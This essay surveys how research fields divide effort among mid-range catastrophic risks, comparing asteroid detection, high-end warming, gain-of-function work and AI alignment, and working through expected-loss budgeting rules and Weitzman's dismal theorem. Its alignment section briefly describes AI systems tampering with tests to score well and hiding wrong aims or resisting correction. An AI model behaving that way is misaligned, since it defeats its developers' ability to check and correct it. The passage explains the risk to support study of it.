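# How research communities allocate effort to risks that are neither likely nor negligible

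## What a mid-range risk is and how research effort is counted

A mid-range risk is a serious harm whose probability over the relevant period is roughly 1% to 30%, which is low but too high to dismiss. Scientific fields differ widely in how much work they devote to such risks, and people who have thought about it disagree over how much is warranted and who should decide. Four cases illustrate the disagreement: asteroid detection, research on high-end climate warming, experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous, and research on keeping artificial intelligence (AI) under its developers' control.

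The limits of the range, 1% and 30%, are a convention. Governments draw similar lines for their own planning. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) sorts national dangers into five bands of likelihood: under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%. The third and fourth bands together nearly match the mid-range. Officials place a pandemic from a pathogen not yet identified in the 5–25% band and give it the highest score for impact.

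### Why the period matters

A probability means little until someone states the period it covers. Suppose a disaster has the same chance r of striking in every year, whatever happened the year before. The chance of getting through one year unharmed is 1 − r, and the chance of getting through T years is that number multiplied by itself T times. The probability of at least one disaster is therefore

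1 − (1 − r)^T.

A hazard with a 0.2% chance of occurring each year has about a 1% chance of occurring over five years, 9.5% over fifty and 18% over a hundred. A minister planning for one parliament and an engineer siting a power station can therefore reasonably put the same hazard in different classes. Multiplying the annual rate r by the number of years T gives nearly the same answer while the total is small, but fails at higher rates. For 5% a year over fifty years, multiplying gives 250%, while the formula gives 92%.

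The UK register rates the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years, so its band for a pandemic implies a probability of roughly 1% to 5.6% a year. At a constant rate, that becomes 40% to 94% over fifty years, which makes a severe pandemic close to something one should expect. For malicious acts, the UK government uses two years because it says such threats change faster. A 5% rating for a terrorist attack therefore implies about two and a half times the annual rate of a 5% rating for a flood, though both appear on the same chart.

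The formula also requires a hazard whose yearly probability stays constant, as it does for asteroids. Warming accumulates, so the chance of a 4 °C rise by 2100 can't usefully be divided into equal yearly chances. AI systems change from month to month, so last year's rate, even if known, would be a weak guide to next year's. British officials classify climate change and AI as chronic risks and assess them by a separate method.

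### Where the probabilities come from

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 67 claims about how likely catastrophes are, across 13 kinds of hazard. Most of the numbers come from counted frequencies, models or expert judgement.

Researchers estimate a frequency by counting past impacts or eruptions, working out the average interval between them and converting that into an annual probability. The method's weakness is that records are short. Beard and colleagues imagine asteroids of a size that has a 0.004 probability of striking each year, and an observer with a hundred years of data. By the formula above, the observer has a 67% chance of finding no strikes and would then underestimate the risk. Near misses help because asteroids that passed close by carry information about how often others might hit. The past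 also looks safer than it was because no one survives to record a catastrophe that kills everyone.

Where the record is too thin to estimate a risk, researchers use models. Some are large simulations, such as those of the climate. Most of these were not designed to study catastrophe, so extreme results turn up as outliers, and specialists disagree about whether an outlier is a warning or a fault in the model. Other models are a few lines of arithmetic. If a disaster requires a laboratory infection and then a failure of containment, the analyst estimates the chance of the infection and the chance of the failure given the infection, then multiplies them. This method is less objective than it looks. Two teams that applied the same short chain to influenza experiments got answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million.

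The remaining method is expert judgement. In the review, 45% of sources relied at least partly on opinion without direct support from data or a model, including every source on AI. Pooling opinions can cancel individual errors if the errors are independent, but independence is hard to achieve when the respondents belong to one close community and fill in the survey at the same conference. Pooled answers can also contradict one another. Suppose three experts each estimate the probability that superhuman AI arrives and the probability that it would then be fatal. The first answers 90% and 10%, the second 50% and 50%, and the third 10% and 90%. The median answer to each question is 50%, which implies an overall risk of 25%. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

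Statisticians can give more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. No such questions exist for an unprecedented event, though there are substitutes, such as forecasts of nearer milestones. Beard and colleagues still prefer structured methods to a plain average of expert estimates. In one such method, the Delphi technique, experts answer separately, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers.

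British departments combine data, modelling and expert analysis when they score a hazard, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*.

### The four cases compared

| Case | Main basis for the probability | Usual horizon | Who creates the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid impact | Counted frequencies, supplemented by astronomical models | A century or more | Nobody |
| High-end climate warming | Models | To 2100 | Emitters of greenhouse gases worldwide |
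| Gain-of-function research | A short chain of accident rates, partly judgement | Each year of laboratory work | The researchers and their funders |
| Misaligned AI | Expert judgement | Years to decades | The companies and researchers who build the systems |

Gain-of-function research means experiments that give a biological agent new or stronger properties; the dispute concerns those that could make a pathogen more dangerous.

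The probabilities in these cases differ, and a large asteroid impact is far less likely than the rest. Common estimates are that an asteroid a kilometre across strikes about once every half a million years, a chance of roughly 0.02% per century, which is well below the mid-range. The case is still useful because astronomers can measure the hazard unusually well and a legislature set a target for dealing with it. The chance of high-end warming depends on future emissions and on the threshold chosen, since 3 °C is much more likely than 6 °C. For gain-of-function research, the dispute is about the probability itself. For AI, the large surveys of researchers have produced median answers of about 5% to 10% for an extremely bad outcome, depending on the wording.

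AI alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. A program makes many small adjustments to billions of numbers inside the system until its outputs score well on some measure. The measure is a stand-in for what the engineers want, so a system can score well without doing what they want. A system rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests may learn to write good code, or it may learn to tamper with the tests. A faulty chatbot is mostly a nuisance. The greater worry is a system that carries out long tasks on its own and is capable enough to hide a wrong aim or resist correction, so that people could not undo the damage. Most counts of research effort use the wider category of AI safety, which also includes interpretability (working out what happens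 inside a system), robustness, and tests for dangerous abilities.

### How a field's effort gets allocated

Many separate decisions, rather than a central authority, determine how a scientific community divides its working hours, and most of those decisions are not about the overall balance.

University research runs largely on grants. A public agency or a foundation invites proposals, and specialists in the subject score them, a practice known as peer review. The funder supports the highest-scoring proposals until its money runs out. Journals and conferences also use peer review to choose which papers to publish. Grant reviewers tend to be good judges of whether a project will work, but they compare it with other proposals and seldom consider the harm that might follow from neglecting its subject. A proposal to study a danger with a 5% chance of occurring often has little preliminary data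 behind it, and if two reviewers admire it while a third calls it speculation, its average score can be too low for funding.

Career incentives can also deter scientists from working on risks. Scientists win posts and promotion through papers, citations and being first with a result, but successful work on a risk leads to an event not happening, which nobody can cite. How strong this effect is probably varies by field. *Still a drop in the bucket*, an analysis by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, found that articles related to AI safety had 28 citations on average, against 16 for AI articles generally. A few famous papers may account for much of that gap, but it does not suggest that AI safety research lacks recognition.

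Events also draw researchers from one risk to another. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) traced two decades of literature on global catastrophes and found a dip in 2020. Output on pandemics rose that year, while output on every other topic fell or stayed flat. They tentatively suggest that COVID-19 drew people away from other dangers. If so, researchers shifted their effort quickly, but after the harm had begun.

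Governments can also direct effort to a risk by mandate. A legislature orders an agency to do a job and sometimes votes the money for it, as with NASA's separate budget for planetary defence. Official planning can also leave dangers out. Planners using the UK risk register are asked to prepare for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of an event once officials have excluded highly unlikely extremes. This keeps plans affordable, but it means the extremes are excluded before anyone has considered how much damage they would do.

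Executives, who answer to investors and customers, set company budgets. These budgets matter more for AI than in the other cases, because a handful of companies build the most capable systems and own much of the computing power needed to experiment on them. An executive can move fifty engineers onto a safety problem in a week, then move them off again, and outsiders may never hear of either decision.

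### What the counts measure

Money is the most natural measure of effort, since budget lines are public and can be compared from year to year. It works well for an agency with one task, but badly where companies keep their accounts private or where managers can label a multipurpose project as they like. Prices also differ, so the same sum might buy a telescope component or several years of a theorist's time.

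Counting full-time workers avoids the price problem. The counter usually goes through organisations' staff pages and publications and makes an informed guess at the number in each. People at large companies who spend a third of their time on a subject are often missed. Past numbers are even harder to estimate. A counter who assumes that an organisation has always had its present staff will overestimate the field's early size and so underestimate its growth.

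Shares of papers allow comparison across a whole discipline, but they depend heavily on definitions. In *Whose Safety?*, a study of how AI safety research treats racial harm, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract. Safety made up 6.4% of the papers accepted in 2025. The ETO analysts used a much broader definition, which should give a higher share, but they found about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, or only some 2% of all AI research. The difference is partly due to the denominator, since ETO used AI research in general and Silva used a set of selective conferences, and partly due to the dates, since Silva's figure for 2023 was 1.5%.

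Silva also checked the classification against one by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, who had classified papers from many of the same conferences. Silva's classification counted 27% of their safety papers as safety and most of the rest as reliability research or general machine learning. The results differed because Roytburg and Miller counted general robustness as safety and Silva did not. Any estimate of the percentage of AI research that goes to safety therefore needs to include a definition of safety. Counting papers also leaves out work that companies do not publish, and it gives a month's work the same weight as three years' work.

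A cruder method is to search for a phrase. Jehn and colleagues began with 3,437 documents that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and estimated the output at around 150 a year. They had to remove documents that used "existential risk" to describe a patient's illness. The search misses more than it wrongly includes, as they acknowledge, because most research that bears on global catastrophes, such as a virologist's work to improve a vaccine, uses neither term.

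*Betting on the best case* (Jehn, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) counts how often each temperature appears in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, and compares the counts with the probability of that much warming. The IPCC conducts no research of its own, so a mention is only indirect evidence of research effort. Governments also influence the reports, and they requested the one on 1.5 °C. The search includes some temperatures that don't refer to global average warming. Of three mentions of 8 °C in one report on impacts, one concerned local warming in the Arctic and another the temperature that suits salmon. The search can also miss discussions of a 4 °C world that give only the name of the emissions scenario.

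All these measures record the effort put into research, not how much danger the work removes. They therefore cannot settle whether a field gives a risk proportionate attention, meaning a share of effort that matches the harm that effort can prevent. A 10% probability does not mean that a risk should get 10% of the papers. Two equally likely and equally large dangers may need very different budgets if a million dollars would halve one and barely reduce the other.

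There are four competing views on how research communities should respond to mid-range risks. The expected-loss view is that effort should follow the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, adjusted for how much a given amount of money or work would lower the risk (its addressability). A second view gives the worst outcomes extra weight, because some losses are irreversible and because some risks have fat tails, meaning that probability falls so slowly that extreme outcomes can dominate the average. The evidence-first view is that opinions about probability are a poor reason to redirect scientists, and that funding should grow as observations and testable theories accumulate. The fourth view focuses on scientists' incentives and holds that, whatever the right share of effort is, a field will not supply it until grants, jobs and credit reward the work.

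## The view that effort should follow expected loss

People who hold the expected-loss view treat a rare disaster as a steady yearly loss. If a tsunami kills 250,000 people once a century, it kills 2,500 a year on average, and a government can compare that figure with the yearly cost of sirens, drills and public education. Richard Posner, an American appeals judge and law professor, used this example in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006), after the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004. He judged that warnings would probably cost less than the losses they prevented, while moving people away from most coasts would cost more. He had already applied the method to larger disasters in his book *Catastrophe* (2004).

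The argument for the view is that a research community has a limited number of working hours and should not waste them. If moving an hour from one danger to another would prevent more harm, the present division allows avoidable harm, whatever the reasons for it. Probability only discounts the harm, so a 5% chance of a harm counts for a twentieth of it, and nobody has to decide whether 5% is "likely". A funder who acted only on dangers above even odds would ignore every mid-range risk, including those that came true. Under this view, a risk that no amount of work can reduce gets no effort, however frightening it is.

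The view that effort should follow expected loss does not depend on unusual ethics. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue from the cost-benefit analysis governments already use that the United States should spend more on preventing catastrophes.

Posner's quick test for neglect was to divide what a society spends each year against a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause. The result is the yearly probability at which that spending would make sense. Parson (2007) goes through the calculations in *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book. At the time, about $4 million a year was spent finding and tracking dangerous asteroids. Posner valued the loss from a two-kilometre asteroid at $3 quadrillion (1.5 billion deaths at $2 million each), which implies a probability of about one in 750 million a year. The scientific estimate was one in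 250,000. For a biological attack on the United States, Posner's figures implied a probability of two in a million a year, while Parson's own guess was between one in 10,000 and one in 100.

The test doesn't always imply that spending should increase. After Parson corrected Posner's figures for abrupt climate change, the implied probability was about one in 10,000 a year. This was roughly in line with expert estimates, so spending on that risk might have been about right.

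### The proportionality rule

Posner's test compares totals, but a funder needs to know what the next dollar would achieve. Later writers, many of them advising charitable donors, broke that question into three factors: importance (how much is at stake), tractability (how much progress a given percentage increase in effort would bring) and neglectedness (how little effort the problem already gets). Turning these factors into a rule requires an assumption about how quickly returns to effort diminish.

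Returns are often assumed to be logarithmic, so that each doubling of effort brings the same gain. Cotton-Barratt defended this view for research fields in *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), citing data on drug approvals and other kinds of progress. The argument assumes that a field contains many problems, that their difficulties are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, and that hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each tenfold rise in difficulty brings about as many solutions as the last but takes ten times as much work. In one of Cotton-Barratt's simulations, where researchers worked on all the problems in parallel, the rate of return after 1,000 units of work was about a quarter of the rate after 200, compared with a fifth for a logarithmic curve.

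Similar reasoning applies to a single problem of unknown difficulty. If solving it might take anywhere from a thousand to a billion hours, and the required time is equally likely to fall within each doubling in that range, then each doubling of effort adds the same chance of success.

The rule follows in a few steps. Call the probability of risk i p_i, its harm H_i and the money spent on it x_i. Let a_i stand for addressability, measured here as the part of the risk that a given percentage increase in spending removes. Apart from a constant that depends on where spending began, the expected loss prevented is

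p_i × H_i × a_i × ln(x_i).

One more dollar then prevents p_i × H_i × a_i / x_i, which shrinks as x_i grows. If that figure is higher for one risk than for another, the funder does better by moving money to the first, and has no reason to stop until the last dollar does equal good everywhere. At that point each x_i is proportional to p_i × H_i × a_i. With a total budget B,

x_i = B × (p_i H_i a_i) ÷ (the sum of p H a over all the risks).

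Suppose two risks are equally addressable. The first is a 5% chance of losing 1,000 units, an expected loss of 50. The second is a 50% chance of losing 20, an expected loss of 10. The first should get five times as much effort, so a $60 million budget would be split into $50 million and $10 million. A funder who followed probability alone would give the second risk ten times as much as the first. If the money were split evenly, each dollar moved from the second risk to the first would prevent five times as much loss. The two would deserve equal shares only if the second were five times as addressable as the first.

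The formula accounts for neglectedness by dividing by x_i. Neglectedness affects where the next dollar should go, but not each risk's final share. A risk that nobody works on may deserve almost no funding if its expected loss is small or work can't reduce it.

When the budget isn't fixed, spending on a risk should continue until the last dollar prevents a dollar of loss, which gives x_i = p_i × H_i × a_i. Parson makes essentially this correction to Posner, whose test leaves out a_i and so assumes that 1% more spending always removes 1% of the risk. If it removes only 0.2%, the right budget is a fifth of what Posner's test suggests. A fivefold error is serious for anyone setting a budget, but small compared with the 3,000-fold gap Posner found for asteroids.

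Logarithmic returns are a rough approximation, which Cotton-Barratt expects to fail near the beginning and end of a field, and wherever one discovery would be worth far more than all the others. Alignment research may be such a field. Some jobs don't have diminishing returns at all. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of paying people to haul away a pile of rubbish, where the cost rises roughly in line with the amount removed. Research can also be worth funding before it removes any danger, because it shows which remedies are worth funding. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, offers a method for estimating the value of that knowledge, using asteroid and comet impacts as an example.

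### How large the whole budget should be

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones derived the same product for society as a whole. The ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal three factors multiplied together: the elasticity of the risk (the percentage by which it falls when spending rises by 1%), the probability of extinction, and the value of a life measured in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 years of average consumption. With an elasticity of 0.01 and a 1% risk, safety spending by his formula should be 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8% of consumption.

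Jones then ran a fuller model ten million times, with the risk drawn from between 0% and 2% and wide ranges for how well spending works. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP a year over the period before the risk would materialize, typically about a decade. In a third of the runs it was zero, mostly because the risk was tiny or the spending did little. Addressability can therefore matter as much as probability, which the average doesn't show, and nobody has measured the addressability of AI risk. Even so, Jones told Gilson (2026) that spending at least 1% of US GDP, more than $310 billion a year, would be justified. That would cover every kind of protection, of which research is only one.

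At that scale, risks can't be evaluated one at a time. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) imagine two disasters that are certain to happen unless averted, each of which would halve consumption. If there were only one, people would give up 33% of their consumption to avert it. If the other were also going to happen, they would give up 40% to avert the first, because each unit of consumption is worth more to people who will be poorer. But they would give up only 60% to avert both. If averting each disaster costs 35% of consumption, each project passes a cost-benefit test by itself, yet society does best by averting just one. This problem arises when projects are large relative to the economy or when there are very many of them, and most research budgets are far too small for it to matter.

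### When people must survive every risk

The proportionality rule adds up separate losses. For risks of extinction that isn't quite right, because escaping one is worthless if another kills everyone. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out the best division of a budget in this case. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving all of them is the product

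(s_1 + a_1 v_1) × (s_2 + a_2 v_2) × … × (s_n + a_n v_n),

where s_i is the chance of surviving risk i with no spending and v_i is the money spent on it. Addressability here means the number of percentage points that each unit of money adds to the chance of survival, and it stays constant, so returns are linear.

If the chances of surviving two independent catastrophes are 4% and 40%, the chance of surviving both is 1.6%. Raising the first from 4% to 9% increases the chance of surviving both to 3.6%, while raising the second from 40% to 80% increases it to 3.2%. A five-point improvement on the worse risk therefore helps more than a forty-point improvement on the other.

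The best allocation depends on the ratio c_i = s_i / a_i, which Elga and colleagues call "complacency". A low ratio means that survival is doubtful or that money works well. Rank the risks from the lowest ratio to the highest. If the total budget is T and the k lowest-ranked risks receive money, each gets

v_i = T/k + (average ratio of those k risks − c_i),

and the others get nothing. To find k, one takes the largest number of risks for which this formula still gives the last one a positive amount. Spending a unit on a risk raises its ratio by one, so the rule amounts to bringing the lowest ratios up to a common level.

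Suppose, for example, that the budget is 1 and three risks have survival chances of 20%, 40% and 90%. Spending the whole budget on one risk would raise its survival chance by 40, 50 or 9 percentage points, respectively. The ratios of survival chance to possible gain are 0.5, 0.8 and 10, so the first risk gets 65% of the money, the second 35% and the third nothing. The overall chance of survival rises from 7.2% to 23.8%. An even split would raise it to only 17.6%.

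The chance of surviving each mid-range risk is already between 70% and 99%. When survival chances are near 100%, their product is close to 1 minus the sum of the risks, and the best plan under linear returns is usually to spend everything where a dollar removes the most risk. Suppose there are two 10% risks, and the whole budget would cut the first by five percentage points or the second by four. Dividing each 90% survival chance by the points the budget would add to it gives ratios of 18 and 22.5. With a budget of 1, the second risk gets money only if the ratios differ by less than 1, so all of it goes to the first.

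Few people would run a research system that way, and they would be right not to, because returns diminish. If each doubling of spending removed five points of the first risk for every four of the second, the logarithmic rule would give them five-ninths and four-ninths of the budget. Elga and colleagues acknowledge that linear returns are unrealistic in most settings. Elga has also agreed, in an online discussion of the paper, that low survival chances make only a modest difference once every chance is above 90%. A point gained on a risk with a 90% survival chance is worth 10% more than a point gained on one with 99%. The largest difference in the mid-range is 41%, between survival chances of 70% and 99%. Uncertainty about probability and addressability will usually be much larger, so the simpler rule is good enough for mid-range risks.

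### How people divide the money

Elga and colleagues also tested whether people find the best allocation unaided. Participants acted as the director of an organisation with $100 million to divide among three risks. They saw the probability of each disaster and how far the full budget would reduce it. Each participant completed six tasks from a set of 120. Across two experiments, 2,072 people in the United States finished and passed an attention check.

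Participants spread the money too evenly. On a measure of spread that reaches 1.10 for an even three-way split, their allocations averaged 1.03, while the best possible allocations averaged 0.83. The statistical test appears to use the average answer to each task, which may exaggerate the effect. If people each favor a different risk, averaging their answers makes their allocations look more even than they were.

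Participants also gave too little to the risks with the lowest chance of survival. Elga and colleagues fitted a formula with one weight for survival chances and another for addressability. The best allocations implied weights of 3.63 and 2.98, while those in the first experiment implied 0.97 and 2.39. So participants paid reasonable attention to what money could achieve but much less to how bad the odds already were. Rewording the task in terms of survival didn't help, and neither did showing by what factor the full budget would multiply each survival chance. Of the people who saw the version with those factors, 59% failed the attention check.

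The participants were members of the public, not grant officials, and the survival chances ranged from 1% to 99%, so many of the risks were far worse than any mid-range risk. Real projects also have diminishing returns, which makes an even split less of a mistake. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each labelled with an estimate of how far it would reduce the total risk. This remedy is still relevant to research funders, who normally judge proposals one at a time.

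### Whether the worst disasters carry the largest expected losses

Small disasters are much more common than large ones. If probability falls faster than harm rises, moderate disasters account for most of the expected loss, and low spending on extreme ones may be correct. Parson raised this possibility for climate change and bioterrorism in 2007. Vasco Grilo later expressed it mathematically in *Saving lives in normal times is better to improve the longterm future*, an essay on a forum about effective charity.

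Grilo's example is war. The number of deaths in a war roughly follows a power law, so the chance that a war exceeds a given number of deaths falls as a power of that number. Grilo set the exponent at 1.6, the average of published estimates. The probability density (the relative frequency of wars of a given size) is then proportional to deaths raised to the power −2.6, and deaths multiplied by density is proportional to deaths raised to the power −1.6. On that basis, wars a thousand times as deadly should get 0.00158% as much spending.

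One of the calculation's two faults is that it compares wars of exactly one size with wars of exactly another, whereas any real policy acts on a range of sizes. After a reader pointed this out, Grilo recalculated using ranges and found that preventing wars with 10–100 deaths would save 251 times as many lives as preventing wars with 100,000 to a million deaths.

The other fault, which reverses the result, is that Grilo's density exponent is too high by one, because the published exponents already describe the density. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, fitted a density exponent of 1.53 to the 51 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 that killed at least 7,061 people in battle. The expected deaths from wars that kill between x and 10x people are proportional to x^(2 − β), where β is the density exponent, so they fall with severity if β is above 2 and rise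 if it is below. At 1.53, wars with one to ten million deaths account for nearly nine times as many expected deaths as wars with 10,000 to 100,000.

The historical record supports Clauset's exponent, which is the lower one. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) puts battle deaths in the Second World War at 16.6 million. About one in 60 of the wars in Clauset's sample should grow that large under his exponent, compared with about one in 250,000 under Grilo's. In fact, one in 51 did.

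The general point still holds despite the bad example, because how expected loss changes with severity depends on the hazard. For asteroids, Parson reports an average of 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, almost all from the largest and rarest impacts. For wars, a power law with an exponent below 2 can't hold without limit, because it would make the average loss infinite and the world's population is finite. Grilo also found that the most extreme yearly war deaths, as a share of world population, are rarer than a power law predicts. A funder who has good data on a hazard should therefore check which severities account for most of its expected loss before assuming that the worst case matters most.

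Counting deaths leaves out irreversible harm. People can rebuild after a disaster that kills a tenth of them, but not after one that kills everyone. Defenders of the expected-loss view can account for this by making H larger, but the recommended effort is sensitive to how much larger. When Jones included the welfare of as many future people as are alive today, the best budget in his central case rose from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. Grilo also gave severe disasters extra weight, by assuming that saving a life is worth more when fewer people survive, but still concluded that probability falls fast enough with severity to outweigh this. In the discussion that followed, Cotton-Barratt objected that Grilo's power law for population loss comes close to assuming that extinction can't happen.

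Cotton-Barratt also replied that some risks have no historical record. The largest events sometimes have a different cause from the smaller ones, and then no curve fitted to the smaller ones can predict them. He thinks nearly all the risk of extinction in a given year comes from powerful new technology, a risk that past wars and epidemics would not reveal. Grilo accepted that such causes may exist, but answered that it would beg the question to assume they are likely enough to make extreme disasters the better target. Data on past disasters can't show who is right about this. For engineered pathogens and misaligned AI, a funder who follows expected loss has to take the probability from theory and expert judgement, and critics of the view doubt that either is reliable enough to direct research.

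## The view that the worst outcomes deserve extra weight

Uncertainty about the probability of an extreme outcome can be a reason to spend more on that risk. People who give the worst outcomes extra weight argue that an expected-loss calculation based on a single best estimate leaves out the chance that the estimate is badly wrong. For the largest disasters, that chance may account for most of the expected loss. The best-known argument for this view is in the economist Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). His "dismal theorem" is that, under certain assumptions, the expected loss has no finite value.

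### The dismal theorem

The argument starts from a measure of welfare. Let c be consumption, meaning the goods and services people enjoy after climate damage, with today's level set at 1. A common formula for welfare is

U(c) = −1/c.

The general formula for the utility U of consumption c is U = c^(1−η) / (1−η), where η measures aversion to risk. Setting η to 2, a value Weitzman considers plausible, gives U = −1/c. Halving consumption from 1 to 1/2 then lowers U from −1 to −2, and halving it again lowers U to −4. As c approaches zero, U falls without limit.

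Weitzman then supposes that the growth of consumption over the next two centuries follows a distribution whose spread nobody knows. He likens the spread to climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air.

Analysts have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, which rarely include extreme events. They must therefore average over all the spreads consistent with the data, which fattens the tail. Suppose that a quantity follows a bell curve whose standard deviation is either 1 or 2, with equal probability. The chance of a result more than 4 units above the mean is then 1.1%, three times the chance under a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5. The chance of a result more than 8 units above the mean is over 300 times the chance under that single curve. If analysts start with no view about the scale of the spread and average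 over every possible value, the result is a distribution whose tail falls only as a power of the distance from the mean. More observations thin this tail, but with any finite number it remains fatter than a bell curve's.

The last step combines the fat tail with the welfare formula. In Weitzman's model, the logarithm of consumption has a fat tail. Each equal step down in that logarithm multiplies the harm by a constant factor, while the probability falls only as a power of the total drop. Harm therefore grows faster than probability shrinks, and the probability-weighted sum of harm grows without limit. Strictly, the theorem concerns the present value of one extra unit of consumption guaranteed in the future, which becomes infinite. With η above 1, the expected loss of welfare is also infinite.

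Weitzman thought there was a limit to what society should sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe. He set a minimum level of consumption, below which people die, and derived it from the value they place on survival. Under his formula, if survival is worth 1,000 times a year's consumption, people would give up 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If it is worth 100 times, they would give up 33%. The sacrifice is now finite, but its size depends heavily on the value of survival, which nobody knows well.

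### A version to check by hand

A simpler calculation shows when an expected loss is infinite. Suppose that the chance of an outcome worse than x is x^(−a) for every x above 1, and that an outcome of size x does damage x^n. Expected damage is then

a × ∫ x^(n − a − 1) dx, from 1 to infinity.

This equals a / (a − n) when a is larger than n, and is infinite otherwise. Dividing the outcomes into bands, each running from some size to twice that size, shows why without calculus. From one band to the next, the probability is multiplied by 2^(−a) and the damage by 2^n. If a is 3 and n is 2, each band adds half as much as the one before, so the total is finite. If a and n are equal, every band adds the same amount, and since there are infinitely many bands, the total is infinite.

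Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, fitted a thin-tailed normal distribution (a bell curve) and a Pareto distribution, which has a power-law tail, to the upper half of the range for climate sensitivity. Both have a median of 3 °C and a 15% chance of exceeding 4.5 °C, but the chance of exceeding 10 °C is 7 in 10 million under the normal distribution and 1.4% under the Pareto distribution.

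The Pareto curve's exponent, a, works out at about 2.97. If damage is the square of the warming, expected damage is therefore finite. If damage is the cube, it is infinite, as the contributions from successive bands show:

| Warming | Thin tail (normal) | Fat tail (Pareto) |
|---|---|---|
| 3–6 °C | 35.5 | 28.1 |
| 6–12 °C | 5.4 | 28.7 |
| 12–24 °C | under 0.000001 | 29.3 |
| 24–48 °C | effectively zero | 29.9 |

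With the thin tail, ignoring everything above 12 °C would barely change the answer, but with the fat tail, the answer would depend on the cutoff. Weitzman admitted that putting probabilities on values above 4.5 °C is little more than conjecture, because past experience is little guide to extremes so far outside it.

A fat tail has little effect if damage rises slowly with temperature. Weitzman noted that a standard economic model put the loss from 10 °C of warming at 19% of output. If that warming happened in 200 years, after growth of 2% a year, people would be 44 times as rich as today rather than 55 times. He thought this loss was far too small for a climate that the Earth last had tens of millions of years ago.

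### Whether the conditions hold

William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs an unusual combination of assumptions. Welfare must fall without limit as consumption nears zero, and the tail must be fat enough relative to people's aversion to risk. He also looked for such a tail in economic data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by more than half in 1.1% of the overlapping ten-year periods, and the tail exponent for the whole set of disasters was about 4.2. He calculated that even an exponent of 3 would produce an infinite result only if η were at least 4, which is higher than economists usually observe.

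This is useful evidence about national disasters but weak evidence about global ones, because a ruined country can import food and receive aid from other countries. The data are also sparse for the largest losses, where the theorem matters most. For falls in output of more than 70%, the estimated exponent dropped to 2.4, and the most extreme observations all came from Liberia.

Nordhaus also proposed a physical limit, inferring from ice-core records that climate sensitivity can't exceed roughly 12 °C. This would cut off the tail of the distribution. Antony Millner (2013) replied in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* that a limit on temperature need not limit the harm. The usual damage formulas leave people with something to consume even when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood. If consumption would actually fall to zero at some possible temperature,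 the loss would again be infinite.

Nordhaus's objection about policy matters more for research. The theorem describes how bad the future might be but includes no action that could change it. If nothing can prevent the worst outcomes, they are the same under every budget and give no reason to prefer one. Millner extended the theorem by assuming that spending makes extreme losses less likely. In his version, if enough spending would make the expected loss finite, society should spend at least that much. Whether a risk can be reduced therefore still matters, even when its worst outcomes are extreme.

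Millner concluded that only the objection to the welfare formula succeeded. Replacing −1/c with −1/(c + v), where v is a small positive number, prevents welfare from falling below −1/v and makes every expected loss finite, whatever the shape of the tail. An outcome with probability p can then change expected welfare by at most p times the gap between the best and worst welfare levels, so sufficiently improbable outcomes stop affecting the choice between policies.

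The difficulty is then choosing v, which means deciding how bad the end of civilization would be. In Millner's example, which has a very fat tail, the value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption varied by a factor of about 100 million as v's counterpart rose from 0.001 to 1. It changed little above that. He also showed that if people differ enough in their aversion to risk, total welfare can fall without limit even when each person's welfare has a floor. Asking a sample of citizens what they would pay could therefore miss the few people whose aversion to risk dominates the total.

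A finite estimate of the loss can still justify drastic action. In *Understanding the Improbable*, a survey of fat tails in environmental economics, Conte and Kelly (2021) describe a model in which consumption can't fall below 0.5% of its present level. People in that model should pay about 10% of consumption each year to prevent all warming. By one estimate, an economy without carbon emissions would cost 7.4% of world output. Eliminating emissions is therefore worth its full cost in the model, and the policy would be the same if the loss were infinite.

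### Whether the argument can rank catastrophes

If several dangers have infinite expected losses, a funder can't use expected loss to rank them. Infinity multiplied by 1% is the same as infinity multiplied by 10%, so the calculation gives no reason to work on a likely catastrophe before an unlikely one. Weitzman listed other risks the theorem might cover, including pandemics, asteroids, nanotechnology and runaway computer systems. Remedies can have fat tails too, and he mentioned nuclear power and schemes to cool the planet as examples. He conceded that his principle might "freeze all progress" if people took it literally.

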